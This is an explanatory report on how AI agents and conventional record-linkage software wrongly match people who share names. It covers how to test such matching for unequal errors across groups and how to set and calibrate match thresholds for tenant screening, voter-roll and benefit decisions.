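The system separated the test groups well. People under US sanctions had average risk scores between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the model, and people with presumably clean records averaged below 0.03. But the clean group consisted of prolific computer scientists, whose papers and university pages probably fill the first ten search results. For a bus driver with no web presence, all ten could be about other people. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may confuse people who share a name, but their test doesn't measure how often this happens.

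### How one false link joins two people

The agent might collect these three records for Marcus Williams:

| Record | Name | Birth year | City | Other detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rental application | Marcus Williams | 1988 | Columbus | Bus driver |
| B: news report | Marcus Williams | Not given | Columbus | Burglary arrest |
| C: court file | Marcus Williams | 1979 | Columbus | Burglary conviction |

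Records B and C belong to the convicted man, and record A belongs to the applicant. Nothing in A conflicts with B, so a careless comparison links them. If the system then links A to C because both are linked to B, it attributes the conviction to the applicant without comparing the birth years in A and C.

In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure with restaurants. A record containing only the name "Sakura Sushi" joined a branch in Portland to one in Seattle. They also measured the effect on a benchmark of five million records. Their matching program reached an F1 of 99.3 percent on test pairs, but when they grouped each record with its single best match, the groups had an F1 of only 66.7 percent. When they followed every chain of matches, the F1 fell to 0.2 percent.

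Their remedy is to compare up to three records from each group before joining the groups, and to block the merge if any pair scores too low or has conflicting identifiers. This brought F1 back to 66.7 percent, but it worked less well on a music dataset where the program made more mistakes. Refusing to chain at all can also miss many true matches. On a set of academic references, following chains recovered enough of them to raise F1 from 32.1 to 88.5 percent.

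These tests used conventional trained programs, but an agent that merges records in the same way would have the same problem. People with common names would be most at risk. In the earlier example, each voter file had about 300 David Johnsons. A record with only that name matches all of them, and chaining would put them in one profile containing 44,850 pairs of different people.

### Profiles that later tasks reuse

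An agent that saves a profile may add more records to it later. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how a profile's size affects the next match. They showed language models either one or 16 verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. With the larger profile, the models wrongly accepted many more records from companies with similar names. The false match rates of the six open models rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.5 to 24.5 percent.

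The models also found many more true matches with the larger profile. But they became only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones, so enlarging the profile mainly worked much like lowering the match threshold.

One wrong record in a profile also made the next mistake more likely. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 30.8 percent of records from a different company with a similar name when the profile held four correct records, and 55.1 percent when one of the four already came from that other company.

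Larger profiles did not raise false match rates for Czech and Bulgarian companies, whose full addresses were usually enough to identify them from one record. A single wrong record still did harm in those cases. If the same is true of people's records, the risk is greatest for people an office knows only by name and city, and for people with long files, such as tenants who move often.

Some memory systems also do not show how doubtful a match was. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assigns each mention of a name to the known person or thing that scores highest on spelling, context and timing. The published formula has no minimum score. The system then links all memories about that person or thing at full strength, and a language model writes a summary with no confidence score. An agent that reads only the summary cannot tell whether the match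 was doubtful. Latimer and colleagues tested how well the system answered questions but did not measure how often it mistook one person for another, so the paper gives no error rate for this weakness in the design.

An agent can instead keep similar names apart until someone asks about them. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for sales agents that marks similarly named companies as easy to confuse but never merges them. If a question could refer to two of them, the agent asks which one the user means. The system got 80 percent of such questions right, and none of eight other systems got more than 40 percent, but there were only 15 questions, so this is about 12 correct answers against six. On 71 questions that tested whether facts about a similarly named company leaked into the answer, it scored 81.7 percent, below the best other system's 90.1 percent. The stronger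 argument for this design is that a person can still correct a mistake, whereas a merged profile may no longer show which facts came from which record.

### A recommendation with no threshold to inspect

Even an agent that picks the right record can describe it wrongly. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) looked for cases where an agent chose one product or customer record but made claims about it that its own evidence did not support. Such errors appeared in 0.4 to 54.1 percent of runs, depending on the model and task. Some contradicted the evidence or presented the user's request as a fact, but in telecom customer service, all of Qwen3-32B's errors came from mixing up two entities. These errors also appeared in 17.1 percent of the telecom runs that the model completed correctly, so checking only the final decision would miss them.

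Zhu and colleagues reduced the share of shopping runs with such errors from 51.4 to 6.2 percent by checking risky claims against evidence about the chosen product. The same check could remove another man's conviction from a correct profile. It wouldn't help if the agent had chosen the convicted man's file instead, because it doesn't change that choice.

An auditor can compare a conventional program's match score with its threshold, but an agent may give only a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons. Chernakov and colleagues' agent gives a score, but the score combines how serious the reports are with how likely they are to concern the customer. A likely match to a minor offence and a doubtful match to a terrorist attack could therefore get the same score. Chernakov and colleagues also say calibration remains unsolved, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30 percent probability.

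Developers can sometimes obtain a match score from the model. Han and colleagues calculated one for the open models by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". But for profiles of at least eight records, Qwen2.5-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.9999 or more in 90 percent of its decisions, including 83 percent of the wrong ones. Raising the score threshold would therefore do little to separate correct decisions from wrong ones.

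### How agents could reduce errors

The best argument for agents is that they can look for the fact that settles whether two records belong to the same person. RealPage's software accepted a mismatched birth year. An agent could open the court file, see that the convicted Marcus Williams was born in 1979, and clear the applicant. In the Iowa voter data, the last four Social Security digits distinguished people with the same name very well. The commercial models in Chen and Zhang's historical test almost always told people apart once they had good descriptions of both.

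Whether agents achieve this in practice is less certain. Claude Opus 5 made good use of the right document when it opened it, but GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't. No published study appears to have compared how often an agent and a fixed linkage program choose the wrong person when given the same ordinary applicants, including people who share their name with many others.

The fact that would settle a match also has to exist somewhere the agent can reach. Court files often lack Social Security numbers, and an agent cannot use a placeholder birth date to tell two refugees apart. Agents could therefore make fewer mistakes overall but give the least help to people whose records are already poor.

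## How should a matching agent be tested for unequal errors?

A tenant-screening company could replace its old software with a more accurate agent and still turn away more people from one group because of strangers' court records. Average accuracy would not reveal this. The company needs a test that counts wrong matches and wrong refusals separately for each group, with steps that another team could repeat:

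1. Before seeing any results, write down the decision the agent will make, the groups to compare and the highest error rate the company will accept.
2. Collect records for which an independent source shows who is who.
3. Run a rule that cannot make mistakes on these records, to find faults in the test data.
4. Draw a random sample of different-person pairs and a separate sample of hard ones.
5. For each group, measure how many true matches blocking loses, then how many false and missed matches the matching step produces.
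6. Repeat the measurements across the range of thresholds.
7. Run the whole agent and count how often it takes an adverse action against the wrong person.
8. Rerun the same cases with only the names changed.

The team should also publish its prompts, the model version, the rule for assigning pairs to groups, and either the record pairs or the program that generates them. No published study appears to have done all eight steps, but several do some of them well.

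### Records with known answers

The best proof of identity is something the matching program never sees, such as a fingerprint. *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2021) uses Texas court and prison records that carry fingerprint-based ID numbers. The records keep names and birth dates as they were entered for each case, including typing errors, name changes and aliases. The court file lists about 1.3 million people under 1.7 million combinations of name and birth date.

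Knowing the true answers made it possible to compare error rates between groups. A simple rule that required exact agreement on five of six parts of the name and birth date missed 27 percent of true matches for Hispanic people and 19 percent for White people, and 32 percent for women and 21 percent for men. A model trained on a million fingerprint-checked pairs missed 7 percent for both Hispanic and White people, 12 percent for women and 10 percent for men. But the share of women's matches that were wrong rose from 3 to 10 percent, while the share for men fell from 8 to 6 percent. A test that counted only missed matches would have shown improvement for all four groups and left out the rise in wrong matches for women.

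Fingerprint data have limits too. They cover people the police have arrested, who are mostly men, and automated fingerprint systems have error rates of about 0.1 percent for both false matches and missed matches. A team trying to show a lower false match rate than that would have to check apparent errors by hand.

An easier way to get different-person pairs is to use a list in which every record is known to belong to a different person. Gross and Mueller-Smith used the 330,756 people held in nine states' prisons on 1 July 2017. Nobody can be in two prisons at once, so they counted every match as false. Their model matched 2,001 of the 463,969 pairs left after blocking, or 0.4 percent. A list of hospital inpatients on a single night would work the same way. Such a list can't be used to measure missed matches, because it contains no true matches.

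Many teams rely on human reviewers to decide which pairs are true matches. When three research assistants judged each of 5,000 pairs of Texas records, by majority vote they found 92 percent of the true matches, and 4 percent of the matches they declared were wrong. They gave too much weight to names and too little to birth dates, and were especially reluctant to declare matches for Hispanic people and women. If reviewers miss some of one group's true matches and an agent finds them, the test will wrongly count them as false matches.

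A team that has to use reviewers should at least choose the pairs systematically. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) sample pairs by match score, pattern of agreement, number of plausible candidates and gender. For audits of group differences, they recommend a minimum sample for each group and extra pairs from minority groups. In their trial on 50,000 records, reviewing 7 percent of the pairs instead of 23 percent roughly doubled the overall error and made the sample less representative by gender.

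A team can sometimes check links against facts people have reported about themselves. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) describes such an audit of a vendor that links mobile devices to voter records. In 119 links, the voter record agreed with the person's survey answers on gender 61.3 percent of the time, and on both gender and age bracket 21.8 percent of the time. Two random people have the same gender about half the time, so if all the gender data were right, 61.3 percent agreement would mean that about 23 percent of the links were correct. But errors in the survey answers or voter records could also cause disagreement, and 119 links are too few to compare small groups.

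With synthetic records, the team knows which records match but has to choose which errors to add. Giving every group the same errors, as Liu and Frasincar did, hides any effect of errors being more common in some groups' records. The program that adds the errors can also be faulty, as the date rule in Huyut's sanctions test was.

Before testing the agent, every team should run a rule that always matches correctly, such as one that uses the hidden true ID. Any errors the test records for this rule come from faults in the data. If those faults affect one group more than others, perhaps because a program mangles double surnames, the test will show a gap between groups even for a flawless agent.

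### Hard pairs and random pairs

Two people picked at random rarely share a surname, so an agent could correctly reject 10,000 random pairs and still confuse every pair of namesakes. The sample of hard cases should therefore include people who share a name and birth year, fathers and sons at one address, twins, people whose names differ in their original script but are identical in Latin letters, and people with a placeholder birth date. Each group being compared needs the same mix of these cases.

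The random and hard samples need separate error rates. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset that merges aviation accident records from many countries, keeps them separate because a pooled rate would average hard cases with random ones. Suppose an agent wrongly matches 0.1 percent of random pairs and 10 percent of hard ones. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the pooled rate is about 5 percent, which is about half the rate for hard pairs and 50 times the rate for random ones.

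To estimate the error rate in real use, the team should weight the agent's error rates on hard pairs and other pairs by how common each kind is in the company's own files. If hard pairs make up 1 percent of group A's pairs and 5 percent of group B's, the agent's false match rate will be about 0.2 percent for A and 0.6 percent for B, even though it handles each kind of pair equally well for both groups.

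### Which group does a pair belong to?

A false match involves two people, who may belong to different groups. *Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023), an early study of fairness in record linkage, defines two ways to assign pairs to groups. "Single fairness" counts a pair towards a group if either record belongs to it, so a mixed pair counts towards both groups. "Pairwise fairness" gives a separate rate for each combination of groups, such as Black–Black or Black–White.

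Other researchers define minority pairs differently. *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (Moslemi and Milani, 2024) counts a pair as a minority pair if either record belongs to the minority. *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* (Moslemi, 2024) requires both records to belong to the minority and excludes mixed pairs, on the assumption that blocking has already removed them. That assumption is unsafe for records of people, because the records of a Black James Williams and a White James Williams could easily reach the matching step as a pair.

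The choice can create a gap or make one disappear. In this invented test of 10,000 different-person pairs, the agent makes the same 53 false matches in every row:

| How the team counts | Group A (small) | Group B (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Both records in the group | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 25 of 5,000 (0.5%) |
| Any pair with a record from A, against all other pairs | 28 of 5,000 (0.56%) | 25 of 5,000 (0.5%) |
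| By the applicant's group | 26 of 3,000 (0.87%) | 27 of 7,000 (0.39%) |

The last row is the most useful for a matching agent. If the agent links a tenant to a stranger's conviction, only the tenant is harmed, by losing the flat. Shahbazi and colleagues mention that their definitions can be extended this way, by grouping pairs according to only one of the two records, but they do not test it.

Researchers recommend comparing groups on precision (the share of reported matches that are correct) and on the share of true matches found. Most pairs are not matches, so a program that rejects every pair has high overall accuracy for every group. In one test, the researchers changed random letters in the names of computer science faculty in China and Germany, then linked the altered names to the originals. A neural matcher called Ditto found 59 percent of the true matches for faculty in China and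 85 percent for faculty in Germany. Its precision was 77 percent for China and 94 percent for Germany.

But precision depends on how many different-person pairs the test contains, and Shahbazi and colleagues had removed 80 percent of those involving faculty in Germany. If the removed pairs had produced errors at the same rate as the rest, Ditto's precision for Germany would have been about 76 percent, and the precision gap would have vanished, though the gap in missed matches would have remained. A team should therefore calculate precision using the mix of pairs expected in real use, and report it alongside both error rates.

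The team must also decide how large a gap is acceptable. Shahbazi and colleagues tolerate a disparity of up to 20 percent, a figure taken from US employment rules, and measure it by subtracting one rate from another. This test is too lenient when errors are rare. In their simulated no-fly test, 19 percent of one matcher's flags were wrong for Black passengers, compared with 5 percent for White passengers. The 14-point difference is within the limit, but a flag on a Black passenger was almost four times as likely to be wrong.

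### Losses before matching begins

Blocking can discard more of one group's true matches than another's before the matching step. *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* measures this by calculating pair completeness, the share of true matches that survive blocking, for each group. Its worked example has ten records, three of them from a minority. Blocking cuts the 45 possible pairs to 12 and keeps five of the seven true matches, or 71 percent. It keeps all four majority matches but only one of the three that involve a minority record.

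The study also tested a perfect matcher after an unequal blocker, using product listings from Amazon and Google, with Microsoft products standing in for the minority. A blocker that grouped listings by long shared strings of letters had a gap in pair completeness of 18.15 percentage points, and the gap was 18.16 points after perfect matching. A blocker that used short letter sequences had a gap of 1.01 points. Both blockers removed more than 99.6 percent of all pairs, so the usual measure of their efficiency did not reveal this difference. The results show that the loss from blocking carries through matching, but product listings cannot show how large it would be for people.

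Like blocking, an agent's search determines which records the model compares. To test the search, the team can plant the correct record in the database and log whether it appears in the agent's results. Suppose it appears for 98 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, and the model accepts 95 percent of the correct records it sees in both groups. A test that used only ready-made pairs would show no gap, but in real use the agent would correctly match 93 percent of A's records and 76 percent of B's.

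The log should also record how many strangers each search returns, since each one is another chance of a false match.

### Sweeping the threshold

A matcher can look fair at one threshold and unfair at another. Here are the scores that an invented matcher gives to ten same-person pairs from each group:

| Group | Scores | Found at 0.5 | Found at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83, 0.60, 0.30 | 9 | 8 |
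| B | 0.96, 0.92, 0.86, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.54, 0.35 | 9 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the matcher misses one pair in each group. If a cautious official raises the threshold to 0.8, the matcher misses two of A's pairs and seven of B's, because B's correct matches have lower scores.

Changing the threshold also changes how fairly real matchers treat different groups. Shahbazi and colleagues found that Ditto treated all groups of music fairly at a threshold of 0.60 but was unfair to seven of them at 0.65. In one of Moslemi and Milani's product tests, the gap between groups in the share of true matches found was 14 percentage points at a threshold of 0.1 and 1.35 points at 0.5.

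Moslemi and Milani propose measuring the gap at every threshold and adding up the results, which they call score bias:

score bias = ∫₀¹ |rate for group A at threshold t − rate for group B at threshold t| dt

The rate can be the share of same-person pairs accepted, which captures missed matches, or the share of different-person pairs accepted, which captures false matches. When the groups have the same number of pairs, a shortcut is to sort each group's scores and average the absolute differences between scores at the same rank. For the table above, this gives 0.127, an average gap of 12.7 percentage points across all thresholds.

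Score bias can reveal gaps that don't show up in the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of ranking quality. In one test on academic publications, the AUC was 93.3 percent for papers with a female author and 93.9 percent for the others. The AUCs were close because an advantage at some thresholds cancelled a disadvantage at others, where the matcher found different shares of the two groups' true matches.

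The measure has weaknesses as a final verdict because it gives unrealistic thresholds the same weight as realistic ones and doesn't show which group is worse off. It also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score and the threshold by ten would reduce the score bias in the example from 0.127 to 0.0127 without changing any decisions. The team should use the measure as a warning and publish both groups' error rates across the whole range of thresholds, with the planned threshold marked. It should decide separately what to do about any gap at that threshold.

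An agent that gives only a recommendation produces no score, so the team can't compare its error rates at different thresholds. As a rough substitute, the team can run each case 20 times and use the share of runs that end in a match as the score.

### How many pairs are enough?

Finding no false matches in a small test proves little. If the true false match rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. If 300 pairs produce no false matches, the true rate could still be 1 percent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a team needs about 3,000 pairs without a false match, or about 4,750 pairs in total if one false match turns up.

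These numbers apply to every group separately. A test covering five ethnic groups, with men and women counted separately, needs about 30,000 different-person pairs.

A test that finds no difference in error rates between two groups does not show that the rates are equal, because it may have included too few pairs. If the true rates are 0.1 and 0.2 percent, a team needs about 23,500 pairs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hard pairs produce more errors, so fewer are needed. Detecting a difference between 5 and 10 percent with the same probability takes about 430 pairs per group.

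The pairs must also be independent. Eighty people make 3,160 pairs, but each person appears in 79 of them, so one unusual record can affect many pairs. The safest design uses each person in only one pair.

For precision, which usually calls for a less extreme estimate, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues give a formula that accounts for the size of the file:

n = z²p(1 − p)N ÷ (z²p(1 − p) + w²(N − 1))

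The number of pairs a team must check depends on the number of pairs in the file, the expected share of true matches, the margin of error and the confidence level. If an agent has declared 10,000 matches for one group and the team expects 95 percent to be right, the team must check about 1,540 of them to estimate precision, the share of declared matches that are right, to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence.

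A low false match rate per pair can still mean a high risk per person. If the rate is 0.1 percent and errors are independent, an applicant whom the agent compares with 20 namesakes has about a 2 percent chance of at least one false match. With 200 namesakes, the chance is about 18 percent.

### When nobody recorded people's groups

Many banks and landlords do not record their customers' ethnicity, so a test team may have to infer it. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a customer's ethnicity from the ethnic make-up of people who share their surname and of the area where they live.

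Language models may infer ethnicity more accurately than BISG. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 83.8 percent on a sample of 10,000 Florida voters, and BISG scored 68.2 percent. The sample had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, which lowers BISG's score because it does best on White voters. BISG also had only each voter's county, although it often uses much smaller areas. The paper also reports accuracy of up to 84.7 percent for language models against BISG's 68.2 percent, but the 84.7 percent comes from a different sample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8 percent.

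Gemini's largest improvements over BISG were for Black and Asian voters. It identified 81.7 percent of Black voters, compared with 48.8 percent for BISG, and 72.8 percent of Asian voters, compared with 48.5 percent. Much of the gain came from first names, which the standard version of BISG ignores.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups together. Suppose an agent makes false matches for 4 percent of Black applicants and 1 percent of White applicants, and the two groups are the same size. The table uses the Florida accuracy figures and assumes, for simplicity, that the method puts everyone it mislabels in the other group.

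| Source of labels | False matches, labelled Black | False matches, labelled White | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 points |
| Language model | 3.6% | 1.5% | 2.1 points |
| BISG | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.3 points |

A team can correct for this if it has self-reported ethnicity for some of the people. In the BISG row, 79 percent of those labelled Black and 37 percent of those labelled White are Black. That gives two equations with two unknowns, and solving them recovers the true rates of 4 and 1 percent.

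The correction fails when mislabelled people have different matching errors from the rest of their group, and there is good reason to expect that they do. Dasanaike found that in North Carolina, BISG mislabelled about 40 percent of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65 percent in the richest. If Black voters in richer areas move less often and have cleaner records, the people BISG labels as Black will have more matching errors than Black voters in general, and the gap may look larger than it is. Gemini's errors for Black voters had no statistically significant link with income.

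Names cause a similar problem for both methods. A Hispanic woman named Garcia is easier to label correctly as Hispanic than one named Miller, and she shares her surname with more Hispanic people. The people with the most reliable labels may therefore be the ones with the most false matches. Self-reported ethnicity from even a few thousand volunteers would be a valuable check.

### Testing the whole agent

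The last stage tests whether the wrong person comes to harm. The team builds a closed copy of the agent's working environment, with a search tool, court files, news reports and buttons to approve an applicant, decline one or refer the case to a person. Each invented applicant appears in three versions:

- Neither the applicant nor any namesake has a conviction.
- A namesake has a conviction, but the applicant does not.
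- The applicant has a conviction that the landlord's policy counts.

The second version measures wrongful refusals. The third is necessary because an agent that approves everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

The team should also count referrals. Suppose the agent wrongly declines nobody but refers 3 percent of group A and 9 percent of group B. Group B applicants then wait three times as often and may lose flats to people who are approved sooner. Logging every search and every document the agent opens lets the team trace each wrongful refusal to the step that caused it. Repeated runs show how stable the agent's decisions are, but 3,000 runs on 100 applicants still provide evidence about only 100 people.

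The team can test whether the agent reacts to the name itself by rerunning each case with another name and changing nothing else. For example, they might change Marcus Williams to Brendan Murphy in the application, the news report and the court file. The two names should be about equally common, or the test will mix the effect of ethnicity with that of rarity. The number of namesakes in the database should also stay the same.

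Suppose a team tests 1,000 pairs of cases that differ only in the name, and the agent declines only the first name in 30 pairs and only the second name in 10. Only these 40 pairs help show whether the agent favors one name, because its decision was the same for both names in the rest. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 tests. Language models can also change their answers when nothing in the case has changed, so the team should run some cases twice with the same name for comparison.

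An agent can pass this test and still harm one group more, because the test gives both names equally good records and the same number of namesakes. The team also needs a run in which record quality and the number of namesakes match what each group has in real life.

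## Where should the match threshold be set, and should it differ between groups?

An office can test how many false and missed matches each threshold would produce, but to choose one it must also judge how much harm each kind of error does. A letter sent to the wrong person wastes a little of her time, while wrongly cancelling her benefit may leave her unable to buy food. Evidence that justifies the letter may therefore be far too weak to justify the cancellation.

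### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that two records belong to one person. If the office acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f, where C_f is the cost of acting on a false match. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_m, where C_m is the cost of leaving a true match alone. Acting is better when the first cost is smaller than the second, which means that

p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

This applies the general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) of choosing the decision with the lowest expected harm. If wrongly removing a voter from the roll is ten times as bad as leaving an ineligible voter on it, the match threshold for removal is a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. The table uses invented harm values to show how the threshold changes with the action.

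| Action | C_f | C_m | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking a question, with no penalty for silence | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Account frozen for a day while the bank checks | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Account frozen until the customer proves who she is | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Registration cancelled | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Food benefit cancelled | 200 | 10 | 0.95 |

An agent that can take several of these actions needs a separate match threshold for each. If one threshold applies to all of them, the agent will write too few letters or cancel too many benefits.

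People will disagree about how bad each error is. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites criminal justice estimates that range from 2.6 to more than 15 for how many times as bad one kind of error is as the other. If estimates for voter removals varied as much, the match threshold could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.94.

SAVE's flags fall inside that range. At least 22 percent of the people flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026), so a flag is right at most 78 percent of the time. That is below the 0.91 threshold, and a flag would justify removal only if wrongly removing a citizen were less than about 3.5 times as bad as leaving a noncitizen on the roll. A flag easily justifies an enquiry. The Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office reached a similar conclusion after its own audit, which found that SAVE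 and driver's licence data can reliably confirm that someone is a citizen but can't reliably show that someone isn't without other evidence.

But some letters put the recipient's registration at stake. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes one that gave Anthony Nel, a regular voter in Denton County, Texas, 30 days to prove his citizenship. If half the citizens who get such a letter miss the deadline, its expected harm to a citizen is 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51, and the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.84, which a SAVE flag would not meet.

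The rule can also call for acting on weak evidence. Moslemi suggests a low threshold for no-fly lists, accepting some wrongful identifications to avoid missing criminals, and a high one for merging bank accounts or patient records. A low threshold makes sense for an extra identity check at the airport but much less sense for refusing boarding, because the check would catch most of the same people with far less harm to others who share their names.

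Two penalties may also be too few. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) assigns a separate penalty to linking a record to the wrong person when the right one is also in the file. A hospital that makes this mistake gives a patient someone else's history and fails to find her own. The paper also adds a penalty for making no decision, which lets the program leave doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

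### A score is not a probability

The cost rule requires an accurate match probability, but matching software often estimates it poorly. Enamorado, Fifield and Imai (2018), in *Supplementary Appendix for the Simulation Studies*, tested their linkage program, fastLink, by linking a simulated file of 1,000 people to one of 100,000. The table covers the runs in which 5 percent of values were missing at random and the program accepted only pairs it rated at least 95 percent likely to match. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

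| People in both files | Correct links | Wrong links | Share wrong | Program's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 30 | 13.0% | 0.20% |
| 500 | 497 | 16 | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| 800 | 798 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.00% |

Enamorado and colleagues conclude that the program controls errors well overall and does better when the files share more people. But few bank customers are on a sanctions list, so real screening resembles the first row or is worse. In that row, 87 percent of accepted links were correct, so an office that required a 0.91 probability of a correct match would have acted on evidence that was too weak while believing it was comfortably above the requirement.

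To calibrate a score, an office takes pairs for which it knows the truth, groups them by score and measures how many in each group are true matches. It should look at narrow bands of scores, because an average over everything above the threshold can hide very weak matches. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* reports precision at several thresholds for North Carolina voters, and subtracting one from the next gives the precision of each band:

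| Match score | Share of people linked in this band | Links that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 10.8% | about 37% |
| 0 to 10 | 21.4% | about 92% |
| 10 to 20 | 16.4% | about 99% |
| 20 or more | 50.6% | 99.8% |

With no threshold, 91.2 percent of the links were right, just above a minimum of 91 percent. But the links with negative scores were mostly wrong, and an office that acted on them would do more harm than good. A threshold can also be too high. Raising it from 20 to 25 lost nearly half of the remaining links without improving precision, which stayed at 99.8 percent.

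SAVE's 78 percent is also an average, so an office that could separate stronger flags from weaker ones might find some that justify doing more than sending a letter.

### Making one bar mean the same for everyone

A score can be right on average and still overstate the evidence against people with common names. The next table covers a program that gives every surname the same weight and compares two files in which a random pair has a 1 in 50 million chance of matching, as in the Johnson example. It starts from a score of 30 and applies the surname corrections worked out earlier.

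| Shared surname | Corrected score | Probability of a true match | Uncorrected score needed for 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 26.4 | 0.64 | 32.5 |
| Garcia | 27.4 | 0.78 | 31.5 |
| A name with 100 bearers | 40.9 | 0.9999 or more | 18.0 |

All three pairs have the same uncorrected score, but after the correction only the last one passes the 0.91 threshold. With corrected scores, this single threshold requires the same strength of evidence for everyone.

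The match threshold also needs to be calibrated separately for each script, since Qwen2.5-7B's usual threshold was wrong for names in Malayalam. Separate calibration corrects this if the office has enough checked pairs in each script.

The right threshold also depends on which fields are available. Linkage programs usually skip a blank field, which is safe only if the blanks are unrelated to what the field would have contained. In Enamorado and colleagues' runs with the smallest overlap between files, with 15 percent of values missing, 8.1 percent of links were wrong when the blanks fell at random and 14.5 percent when a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself. These runs contained only 200 true matches, so the exact difference is uncertain. An office can calibrate separately for pairs that have Social Security digits and pairs that have only names and a birth date.

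The number of candidates also limits how probable each match can be. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* gives the example of a John Doe whose record shows only a birth year, 1990. The other file has a John M., a John H. and a John G. Doe, all born that year. At most one is the right man, so if the evidence is equal, none can have a probability above one third. A matcher that scores each pair separately could give each one 0.8. People with common names are again the most exposed to this mistake.

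A threshold calibrated for one model doesn't carry over to new software. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) warns that the thresholds of two linkage models are not directly comparable, so it compares the models over a range of thresholds, separately for people who had moved and people who had not. An office that updates the model behind its agent should assume that a threshold of 0.95 now means something different until it has checked.

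### One bar or two?

Suppose an election office has calibrated its match scores and compares two groups, A and B. People in group B have more namesakes than people in group A, so a smaller share of their candidate pairs are true matches and a larger share are doubtful.

| Probability of a true match | A: same person | A: different people | B: same person | B: different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
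| 0.95 | 760 | 40 | 190 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 20 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Lower | 140 | 900 | 120 | 1,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

The office could use a threshold of 0.91 for everyone. Or it could keep 0.91 for group A and lower group B's threshold until both groups have the same false match rate, or lower it further until they have the same missed match rate. In the last column, each wrongful removal adds ten points and each missed match adds one.

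| Policy | False match rate, A and B | Missed match rate, A and B | Wrongful removals in B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bar at 0.91 | 4.0% and 0.7% | 24% and 62% | 10 | 1,050 |
| B's bar at 0.75, for equal false match rates | 4.0% and 4.0% | 24% and 32% | 60 | 1,400 |
| B's bar at 0.50, for equal missed match rates | 4.0% and 6.7% | 24% and 24% | 100 | 1,760 |

Here, making the groups more equal on this measure multiplies wrongful removals in group B by six or ten. The office could instead equalise false match rates by raising the match threshold for group A, which would protect people in A from wrongful removal but leave more outdated registrations on the roll.

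If a match helps the person, for example by proving that a claimant qualifies for a pension, missing 62 percent of group B's true matches would be a serious injustice. Setting the threshold by how harmful each kind of error is already addresses this. If wrongly refusing a pension is ten times as bad as wrongly paying one, the threshold drops to 0.09 for everyone, and the program finds many more of B's true matches.

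Separate thresholds for each group are better justified when the scores are not calibrated. If a program ignores name frequency, matches scored at 0.95 might be correct 95 percent of the time in group A but only 75 percent in group B. A higher threshold for B would then prevent many wrongful removals, but it would be a crude fix for a problem that calibration can correct directly.

The false match rate is also an unreliable target because it depends on how many record pairs remain after blocking. Comparing wrongful removals per registered voter avoids this problem.

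### Why the rates cannot all be equal

The conflict in the example is mathematical. Chouldechova derives an identity for any yes-or-no decision, which in the terms used here is

false match rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − missed match rate)

where b is the base rate, the share of pairs that are true matches. In the example, b is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so b ÷ (1 − b) is 1 for A and one third for B. If both groups have the same precision and the same missed match rate, B's false match rate must be a third of A's. Equalising it means giving up one of the other two.

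Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended, so if precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

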